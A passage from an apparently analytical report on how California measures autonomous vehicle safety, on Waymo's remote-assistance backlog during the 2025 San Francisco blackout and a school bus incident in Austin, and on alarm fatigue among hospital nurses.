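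The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) also warns that the reports give insight into each company's operations but "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They leave out simulation, testing on private roads or in other states, and everything a company does under a deployment permit, which allows it to serve the public. The last omission is large for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. By the California State Assembly's count, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while its disengagement figures for 2025 cover about 3.3 million.

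People kept using disengagement figures because disengagements are frequent enough to count every year, while judging safety by serious collisions takes much longer. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, from Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of robotaxis, quotes a RAND Corporation estimate that demonstrating safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes billions.

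### The published figures

Waymo has the longest well-known series. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

| Reporting year | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

The first two figures come from The Robot Report, the 2020 figure from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and the last from Consumer Watchdog. Up to 2020, the series looks like steady progress. The 2025 figure is 36% lower than the 2020 one, although by September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The drop is more likely to have come from Waymo using its test drivers for different work than from its cars driving worse, but we can't confirm this from the totals. Waymo had said years earlier that the annual reports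 no longer reflected its overall testing programme.

The 2020 figures also show that a high score guarantees little. Crowe reports that Cruise drove 28,520 miles per disengagement, within 5% of Waymo's figure. But counting test drivers' takeovers was unlikely to reveal the pullover fault behind the San Francisco crash less than three years later.

For 2025, Consumer Watchdog compared Waymo with Zoox and Nuro, two other robotaxi developers. The last column below adds a 95% range, calculated from the counts as if disengagements were independent.

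| Company and year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300–99,300 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600–22,400 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570–735 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,690–2,500 |

The table probably covers only testing with a safety driver. The three companies' 2025 mileage in the table adds up to 4.7 million, which is consistent with the state's totals. The California State Assembly attributes 4.192 million of the state's roughly 9 million test miles to cars without a driver, which leaves at least 4.8 million with one.

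The fall in Nuro's miles per disengagement is too large to be chance, since the company reported more than twice as many disengagements on a quarter fewer miles. The cause could be worse software, a new vehicle, busier streets, more cautious drivers or a broader idea of what to report. Consumer Watchdog also misread an average when its headline said Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements came at random at a steady rate of one per 646 miles, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

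Total mileage is no better as a measure of progress. Companies logged over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2023. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4,498,066 for the next year, and the total then rose back above 9 million. Most of that rise came from testing without a driver, which grew from 552,895 miles to 4.192 million. When a company moves cars from a testing permit to a deployment permit, their miles no longer count toward the total, however well or badly the cars drive.

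### One car with four different scores

An invented example shows how much the score can change while the car's driving stays the same. Suppose a test car meets 1,000 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles, and a takeover always prevents a collision. If nobody takes over, the chance of a collision is 0.1% in 900 of the situations, 1% in 90 and 20% in 10.

| When the driver takes over | What the company reports | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Expected collisions |
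|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any doubt | Every takeover | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| At a 1% chance or more | Every takeover | 100 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| At a 20% chance | Every takeover | 10 | 10,000 | 1.8 |
| At any doubt | Only takeovers that, in simulation, prevented a collision | about 4 | about 26,000 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the score improves a hundredfold as testing becomes more dangerous. The company with the best score got it by letting its car continue through 990 situations in which the others might have intervened. The last row has the same cautious driver as the first, so the roads are just as safe, but the score is about 260 times higher because the company counts only the takeovers that mattered.

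If a poor score loses a company investors or customers, each takeover costs it more, which raises the threshold in the cost rule. That is a bad incentive during a test, when a trained driver is already at the wheel and a needless takeover does almost no harm. The driver should be free to take over as often as seems prudent.

Testing on harder roads has a similar effect. In the next invented example, the car improves by a factor of two on every kind of road from one year to the next, but the company moves most of its testing from easy roads to hard ones.

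| | Easy roads | Hard roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: miles | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Year 1: miles per disengagement | 50,000 | 2,000 | 14,700 |
| Year 2: miles | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Year 2: miles per disengagement | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4,400 |

The overall score falls by 70%. Any company that succeeds can expect a similar drop, because once its cars can handle the easy roads alone, it has little reason to keep paying test drivers to ride along on them. A weaker company can raise its score by driving repeatedly on a quiet road.

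### Causes and collisions

The reports also gave causes, which the companies assigned themselves. Waymo had 63 disengagements in 2017, and The Robot Report lists its breakdown:

- 19 for an unwanted manoeuvre by the car
- 16 for a perception discrepancy
- 13 for a hardware discrepancy
- 9 for a software discrepancy
- 5 for a wrong prediction of what other road users would do
- 1 for a reckless road user

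The Robot Report concludes that technology failures caused 98.4% of the disengagements. That is a fair reading of the labels, but some labels describe what the car did and others describe why something went wrong, so one event might fit both "unwanted manoeuvre" and "perception discrepancy". The labels also don't separate driver takeovers from disengagements the system initiated. This is a serious gap for anyone studying thresholds, because a takeover depends on how nervous the driver is, and only the system's own disengagements depend on a number in the software.

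A disengagement can also cause a collision. In October 2021, a test vehicle operated by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly quotes an account that traces the shutdown to tiny, harmless rounding errors in the software, which could trigger a diagnostic check meant to detect when the car's position estimate was wrong. The check raised a false alarm, and switching off the driving system in response was far more dangerous than the rounding error. Raising the check's tolerance might have prevented this crash, but a shutdown that leaves a moving car with nobody steering it would also be dangerous after a true alarm.

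A comparison across companies could show a positive link between disengagements and collisions, a negative one or none, because it mixes two effects. If one company's cars drive worse than another's, they will probably have more of both. But a company whose drivers wait longer before taking over will have fewer disengagements and more collisions.

The kind of collision may be more informative. The California State Assembly cites a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in which 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This fits the concern that these cars brake when drivers behind them don't expect it. Complaints about such braking led to a federal investigation of Cruise. But the percentage doesn't show how often the braking was unnecessary, because a car that stops correctly for a pedestrian can also be hit from behind.

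### Why the DMV changed the measures

The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that dropped disengagements from its reporting requirements. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents the change in reporting as a modernization that focuses on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. Companies had commented that many disengagements happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially in testing with a driver, and so have the least direct connection with safety. The DMV agreed and said the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

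The invented examples show that the argument is sound, but it came from the companies being measured, which also proposed one of the replacements. A company's permit determines which reports it must file. The table is based on the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, if a person in the car must be ready to take over |
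| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that need no such person |
| Braking events | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must also report collisions under every permit.

### System failures

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report each time a driver takes over during tests in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis, including cases where the system still drives but less well than it should. For each takeover, the company must give the time, the location and the cause in plain language.

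The rule requires companies to report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likely outcomes". A company can no longer leave out a takeover because a simulation shows the car would have missed the obstacle anyway, as in the last row of the example with four scores.

A company still has to judge whether there was a malfunction and whether the driver was responding to it. If a camera fails, the answer is obvious. But suppose every component works as designed, and the software predicts with high confidence that a cyclist will wait when the cyclist is about to pull out. The driver brakes. Engineers might disagree about whether the prediction was a malfunction or an ordinary mistake by a working system.

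Of the 63 events in Waymo's 2017 figures, the 22 hardware and software discrepancies fit the new definition most easily. It is arguable whether the other 41 count, including the 19 unwanted manoeuvres. Counting all 63 gives one event per 5,596 miles, and counting only the 22 gives one per 16,000, so a company could nearly triple its reported miles per event by choosing the narrower reading. The DMV can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure, which would help it check a doubtful classification, but the company doesn't have to list the takeovers it classified as something else.

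### Immobilized vehicles

For cars without a driver, the new measure is the number of immobilizations. The California DMV defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane after which the car can't continue and someone must retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. Companies must report how long the car was stopped, what they tried first, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks.

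These reports should show how an overcautious threshold affects other people. A car that stops whenever its confidence is low may never hit anything, but it can delay a fire engine. San Francisco's transportation authority complained in 2023 about unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours, and until now the DMV has learned of such cases mainly from social media and news reports.

However, the definition depends on how a stop ends, not how long it lasts. If a car blocks a lane for 12 minutes until a remote assistant suggests a way round, the event seems to fall outside the definition, because nobody has retrieved or driven the car. If a remote driver steers a car away after one minute, the event counts. The reporting form makes this less clear by listing "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways to clear a vehicle. If an event counts only when someone retrieves or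 drives the car, the Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco's December 2025 blackout and later finished their trips might not count either.

A maker could therefore reduce its count by hiring more remote assistants, or by waiting longer for a stuck car to recover on its own before sending anyone. Hiring more assistants may help other road users, but waiting longer would make the obstruction worse. The delay won't appear in the recorded durations if the event is never reported. Some immobilizations are also weak evidence about the car. In 2023, activists disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and it is sensible for a car not to drive with an object over its sensors.

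### Braking events

The third measure needs no judgement about causes. Under the California DMV's rule, a braking event is one in which the automated system:

- reduces the car's speed by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph)
- brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds
- does so on a public road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more

UN Regulation 157 requires an emergency manoeuvre at the same deceleration. The table applies the rule to four examples of constant braking.

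| Deceleration | Duration | Speed lost | Posted limit | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 3.0 m/s | 45 mph | Yes |
| 9 m/s² | 0.4 s | 3.6 m/s | 45 mph | No, too short |
| 4.9 m/s² | 3 s | 14.7 m/s | 45 mph | No, too gentle |
| 7 m/s² | 1.5 s | 10.5 m/s | 30 mph | No, limit too low |

Like a designer setting an alarm, the California DMV had to decide which events should count. It says it revised an earlier draft of the reporting rule because that version could have included many harmless or even commendable manoeuvres and misled the public about safety. It limited the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. The reports therefore omit many residential and downtown streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

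Each report must name the type of object that the system perceived, and one of the permitted answers is "no recognized object". A high share of those answers would suggest that a maker's cars brake hard on weak evidence. Companies must also give the distance to the object and the closing speed at the moment that triggered the braking. With these two numbers, anyone can work out how much braking the situation called for. If a car closes on an object at a steady 15 m/s, the braking needed to avoid contact is 15² divided by twice the distance:

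- At 45 m, the car needs 2.5 m/s². Braking at more than 5 m/s² is at least twice as hard as necessary, which suggests a false alarm or an overcautious rule.
- At 20 m, the car needs 5.6 m/s². Hard braking is justified, but the car may have recognized the object late, which suggests a detection threshold that is too strict.

A single report proves neither, since another car may have cut in or a child may have run out. But over hundreds of reports, the distribution of these distances would be better evidence of a maker's thresholds than the number of events. The coordinates also help because they are precise to about 11 metres. If several cars brake hard at the same spot for no recognized object, the likely cause is a map error, a sign or a steel plate.

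The reports can't show whether a reported object was real. If the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the company reports a pedestrian. The reports also don't cover the opposite error, when a car should have braked and didn't.

Makers can also avoid reporting braking events by never letting a car brake at more than 4.9 m/s². At 20 m/s (45 mph), such a car needs 41 m to stop, compared with 29 m at 7 m/s². If an obstacle is 29 m away, the car braking at 4.9 m/s² is still travelling at about 24 mph when it gets there. Imposing this cap would be reckless when the software detects a hazard with high confidence, but a maker might do so for uncertain detections. That could even be an improvement, as early, gentle braking would have been in Tempe. A fall in the number of braking events may therefore mean better perception, a better response to uncertain detections, or a car that brakes too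 softly in an emergency, and collision reports would be needed to tell which.

Rates will also be hard to compare, because companies report their total miles but not how many were on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Two companies that each drive a million miles and report 100 events would both appear to have one event per 10,000 miles. But if the first does 80% of its driving on the faster roads and the second 20%, their true rates on those roads are one per 8,000 miles and one per 2,000 miles.

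### The first filings

According to the California DMV, monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. The DMV does not appear to have published any figures from these reports by early December.

Monthly figures, when they appear, will be noisy. In November 2017, Waymo drove 30,517 miles with a single disengagement, its best month of the year and more than five times its annual average of 5,596 miles per disengagement, as The Robot Report notes. Even if the rate stayed constant at that average, with similar mileage each month, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one month that good in any year.

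The largest gap is in commercial service. Waymo doesn't have to report braking events in its passenger cars because they operate under a deployment permit, although they cover far more miles than its test cars. In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents of robotaxis driving through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If a robotaxi in commercial service drives through a construction zone without getting stuck or hitting anything, the new routine reports show only the distance it drove, unless a police officer sees it and files a notice.

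## Waymo's requests for human confirmation

Waymo's commercial robotaxis have no driver on board to take over. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can ask a remote assistance agent for advice while it continues to drive. This resembles KnowNo's arrangement, except that the car is on a public street and thousands of other cars rely on the same pool of agents.

The most detailed public account is Waymo's February 17, 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, wrote it in reply to questions Markey had sent to seven companies.

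### How a car asks a question

According to the letter, a request works as follows.

1. The software meets a situation in which more context might help and sends a question.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The car continues to make its own driving decisions. In the "vast majority" of cases, it settles the question before the agent replies.
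4. If the agent's advice arrives first, the software can use it or reject it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a question from another car.

Agents answer simple questions, such as whether the cabin is clean, and also provide paths around obstacles. They do not steer the cars or watch them between requests. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police officers and towing. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's thinking time. Waymo did not give the worst-case time, which Markey had also requested.

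The software also sends questions even when it is confident enough to proceed without an answer. Under the cost rule, this makes sense if the car can keep driving while it waits, but a car that has to wait in a traffic lane for a reply should ask only when its confidence is lower.

About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 vehicles, so there is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet completes more than 400,000 trips in that time, so agents can spend at most 106 seconds on the average trip. This supports Waymo's statement that nobody drives the cars remotely, but a weekly average does not show how well the system works in an hour with unusually many requests.

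Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November 2026. With 70 agents, that would be one agent for every 64 vehicles. Waymo says software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile, so more vehicles per agent need not mean slower answers.

Waymo does not publish the thresholds at which its cars request human confirmation, or how often they do so. It told Markey that request rates are trade secrets, and that the number of requests is not material because the cars resolve most questions without human help. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Waymo uses one threshold or many, or whether the threshold changes when the agents are busy.

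### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a human agent to confirm before the car crosses. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion.

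Some signals failed as early as noon, and at first the cars crossed the dark intersections without notable problems. From about 5 p.m., they sent far more confirmation requests than usual. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told the city's supervisors that the scale of the blackout and the software's cautious handling of fully dark signals had together caused the problem, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

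City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during San Francisco's December power outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure probably counts stoppages, since one car can stall several times and Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases.

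SFCTA also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a January conference, a Waymo representative said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The known cases fit that description, but San Francisco cautions in a filing to the state regulator that its records cannot fully show the effect on emergency response.

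The telephone line for emergency crews was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. The line was meant to help when a car blocked the way, but the blackout caused both blocked roads and slow answers.

### How one cause overloads the agents

The following example, in which every figure except the 70 agents is invented, shows how quickly this can happen. If an agent takes 30 seconds over each request, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 900 cars that each send one request every 30 minutes produce 30 requests a minute. If the cars send their requests independently, that number will usually vary by only five or six from one minute to the next, so the agents will practically never receive more than they can clear.

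In a blackout, every car meets one dark signal after another. If each of 900 cars sends a request every five minutes, the agents receive 180 requests a minute. They can clear 140, so the backlog initially grows by 40 a minute. It levels off once 200 cars are stopped waiting for answers, because those cars send no new requests and the other 700 send 140 a minute.

The table shows the size at which the backlog levels off under different conditions, assuming that every car stops until it gets an answer and that there is no random variation.

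| Driving time between questions | Agent's time per answer | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 15 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 2.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 550 | 3.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 550 | 7.9 minutes |

The last row may be the most realistic of the three overloaded cases, because an agent needs more time to judge a crowded intersection where a police officer is directing traffic. Doubling the time per answer makes the average stop more than five times as long.

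The real system's agents also had to serve Waymo's other cities. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the stalled cars also blocked each other. If agents answer questions in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that can't move because the car in front is still waiting. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that poor methods for sorting and assigning excess requests could produce longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. He also considered that the cars might have lost wireless service or been rejecting the agents' advice. Waymo's account of a backlog fits a shortage of capacity, but it doesn't show how well the company managed the queue.

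When a blackout makes many cars ask for confirmation at once, each request also delays every car behind it in the queue. A designer who tests one car at a time will not notice this, because an agent answers within seconds and the low threshold for asking appears harmless. The delay from asking depends on how many other cars are asking for the same reason, so a threshold tuned for independent requests fails when one cause triggers them all. Waymo acknowledges part of this problem. It says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

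Waymo could raise the threshold as the queue grows, following the cost rule for a slow helper. This would shorten the queue, but the cars would take more risks on the night when conditions are most unusual and their scores least reliable. The threshold would need an upper limit, beyond which a car pulls over.

### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo chose instead to give the cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It has not published the details, but basic probability shows why this could help. A signal can look dark because it has no power, or because the cameras have missed a light that is on. Suppose that out of 10,000 signals a car approaches on ordinary days, 5 have no power and the cameras miss 1 that is lit. A signal that looks dark then has a one-in-six chance of being lit and possibly red, so asking a person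 is sensible.

If half the signals in an area have no power, then out of 10,000 signals, 5,000 are dark, and the cameras miss an average of about 0.5 of the 5,000 lit ones. The chance that a dark-looking signal is lit falls to about 1 in 10,000, so it is hardly worth asking a person to confirm that the signal is dark. A car that does not account for the outage will still estimate the chance at one in six. Its score is then badly calibrated, but here the error makes the car too cautious rather than overconfident.

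The outage information has to be current, because power can return one street at a time. It also does not reduce uncertainty about what other drivers will do at a dark intersection. The next event, such as smoke or an earthquake, may leave every car uncertain about something else at the same time, and an outage map would not resolve that.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, and Smart Cities Dive quotes him calling the failure "entirely foreseeable". Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason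 University, made the same point when she said that "California loses power all the time" in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The invented figures support Koopman's case for acting early. With five minutes between questions and 30 seconds per answer, 70 agents can serve 770 cars without a queue. Withdrawing 130 of the 900 cars or adding 12 agents would prevent the backlog. If answers take 60 seconds, the company would have to withdraw 480 cars or add 80 agents. Withdrawing cars takes time because they must finish their trips and find somewhere to park, and it becomes harder once the streets are blocked. Waymo paused its service that evening and sent the cars back to their depots in waves, but the congestion had already formed.

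An operator could use the agents' response time as a warning, much as a robot uses a failure score. If agents normally answer in 10 seconds, the cars could stop accepting new passengers when the average across a city reaches 30 seconds. Some of these pauses would be unnecessary and would cost the company fares, but a car that finishes its trip and parks causes far less disruption than one that stops at an intersection.

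At a hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized for the disruption. SFCTA reports that the company described adjustments to its driving software, more training for the people who answer the emergency line, and a system for prioritizing problems. City officials objected that its communication with emergency services was unacceptably slow and that moving its cars was not their job. Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews. They declined to disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators the company had per operating car, or when it would increase its capacity. The worldwide totals Waymo had published two weeks earlier do not establish the number of operators per car, because they do not show how many agents could have helped in San Francisco at 6 p.m. on a Saturday.

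### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received an answer while it waited, but the answer was wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident in a preliminary report whose findings may still change.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus from behind. The car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

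The car's first decision was correct, and it would have obeyed the law without help if it had stayed where it was until the bus moved off. In the cost rule, r is the chance of failure after asking, and in this case asking caused the failure. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered as they did.

Waymo stresses that its software can reject advice, and says in its letter that it tests the refusal of unsafe paths in every release. That protection may not have applied in Austin. A path past the bus can be clear of obstacles even when passing is illegal, so a collision check would find nothing wrong. The agent had also supplied a fact instead of a path, and the software could have caught the mistake only by comparing the answer with its own camera images.

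Suppose, as an invented example, that the software considers it 90% likely that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer this question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

**0.90 × 0.02 / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 16%**

If driving past a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting another minute, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 0.1%. Even if two independent agents, each right 98% of the time, both answered "No", the chance would still be about 0.4%, so the car should stay put. If the software had started at 50%, a single "No" would have reduced the chance to 2%, which is still too high.

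An answer that keeps a car stopped needs much less checking than one that lets it move. Waymo could require the software to confirm that the stop arms have folded away before it accepts a "No". Cars would occasionally wait a long time behind a parked bus with a faulty stop arm, but a second, more experienced agent could then take over.

To guard against agents' mistakes, Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of question, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certification immediately after an error. It also measures their accuracy and handling time. Pressure to answer quickly can make agents less accurate, particularly those who get many needless questions. Waymo has not published an error rate, so outsiders cannot estimate r.

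### School buses since the recall

Waymo had recalled its software over school bus violations before the Austin incident. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the violations to a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished updating the fleet on November 17, eight weeks before the agent in Michigan answered "No". The update made the cars prioritise staying still over getting out of the way. According to the filing, it also included other improvements around school buses, but the preliminary findings suggest that an agent's answer could still set a stopped car moving.

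In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and writes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, but the company refused. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Human drivers are unreliable too, since five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo car one morning. Still, a pause of a few hours a day would have cost Waymo some fares, while guarding against a car hitting a child.

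On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked in 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after November 2025 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or a witness. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles.

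One of the two recalls that Waymo announced in late November 2026 also concerned cars moving off too early. According to Rivers, the cars had stopped for police hand signals but did not stay stopped. Cruise's car in San Francisco made a similar error when it stopped after the collision and then pulled over.

### When nobody answers

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars ask for help. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, treats this as hiding the cars' true level of autonomy. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that the figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. That objection is partly valid, as it was for California's disengagement counts, but it applies less strongly to other figures, such as the slowest 1% of response times, the share of questions sent from a car standing in a traffic lane,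 and the share of answers that were wrong.

Markey's office also criticizes transmission delays, which averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way. Such delays matter a great deal when someone steers a car remotely, but when someone advises a car that drives itself, they matter less than the time a question spends in the queue. In the blackout, cars stood still for minutes. In Austin, the stop arms were still extended when the car moved off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them. The office also asks whether the Austin agent had a US driving licence. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan.

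A more useful comparison is what each company's vehicles do when they get no answer. The truck developer Aurora makes the broadest commitment, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The table summarizes all seven replies.

| Company | Response to a missing answer or a lost connection |
|---|---|
| Aurora | If an agent does not respond "for whatever reason", the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. |
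| Zoox | The car can pull over without a connection. Zoox also monitors its agents' workload and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. |
| Motional | The car usually stops or slows to a crawl before it asks. If the connection fails, it moves to a safe position or stays in one, and field staff may come to help. |
| Nuro | After a total loss of connection, the car brings itself to a safe state. |
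| Waymo | After a loss of connection, the car can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. |
| Tesla | The reply gives no procedure. As a last resort, an operator can drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph. |
| May Mobility | The reply gives no procedure. |

Most of these replies concern a broken connection, which a car can detect at once. But Waymo said the problem in the blackout was slow answers, and a car whose connection still works has no obvious point at which to stop waiting. It needs a time limit as well as a confidence threshold. If an answer normally takes 10 seconds, the car could wait 30 and then either treat the intersection as a four-way stop or pull over, depending on its confidence. None of the companies gives such a limit. Aurora's commitment covers slow answers in principle, but a freeway shoulder has more room than a city street, where hundreds of cars might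 be looking for a parking space at once.

Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition, the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue, to include a minimum standard. Without one, a company could count a stop in the middle of an intersection as a minimal risk condition. He says a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than the one Waymo claims if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

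Only Zoox's reply describes taking cars off the road when its agents are overloaded. This directly addresses the cause of the backlog, but it depends on someone setting the workload limit low enough that the cars can still reach a parking place when they are told to leave the road.

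## How people respond to frequent false alarms

A request for help is useful only if the person who receives it responds in time and looks carefully. People who receive many false alarms may respond more slowly, less often or less carefully, an effect researchers call alarm fatigue. Hospitals are a good place to study it because bedside monitors log every alarm and cameras can record when a nurse arrives.

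The danger of alarm fatigue became widely known in 2010, when a patient died at a US hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue and 27 ways of measuring it, 16 of them questionnaires. Nurses who feel worn down by alarms may still respond quickly, so studies that time responses are more useful than questionnaires for choosing a threshold.

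### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

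Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, only about 3% of the audible alarms, and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of the alarms they judged, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would be too. Other hospitals have similar problems. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites earlier estimates that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms require no action.

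One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour over the six-day stay, some for the high heart rate and others for the irregular rhythm itself. Raising the limit to 150 and changing the rhythm alarm to a silent message would have stopped most of them.

The other was the patient with 45% of the judged alarms, whose heartbeat gave only a weak signal in six of the monitor's seven electrical leads. So the software missed beats and raised alarms for a slow or stopped heart. The seventh lead had a strong enough signal, and the remedy was to make the software use it. Changing the alarm limit would not have corrected the heartbeat count.

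Even a true alarm may need no response. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, but treatment guidelines do not recommend drugs for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening. Many researchers therefore count actionable alarms, which are those that staff acted on or should have acted on.

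### How long nurses take to respond

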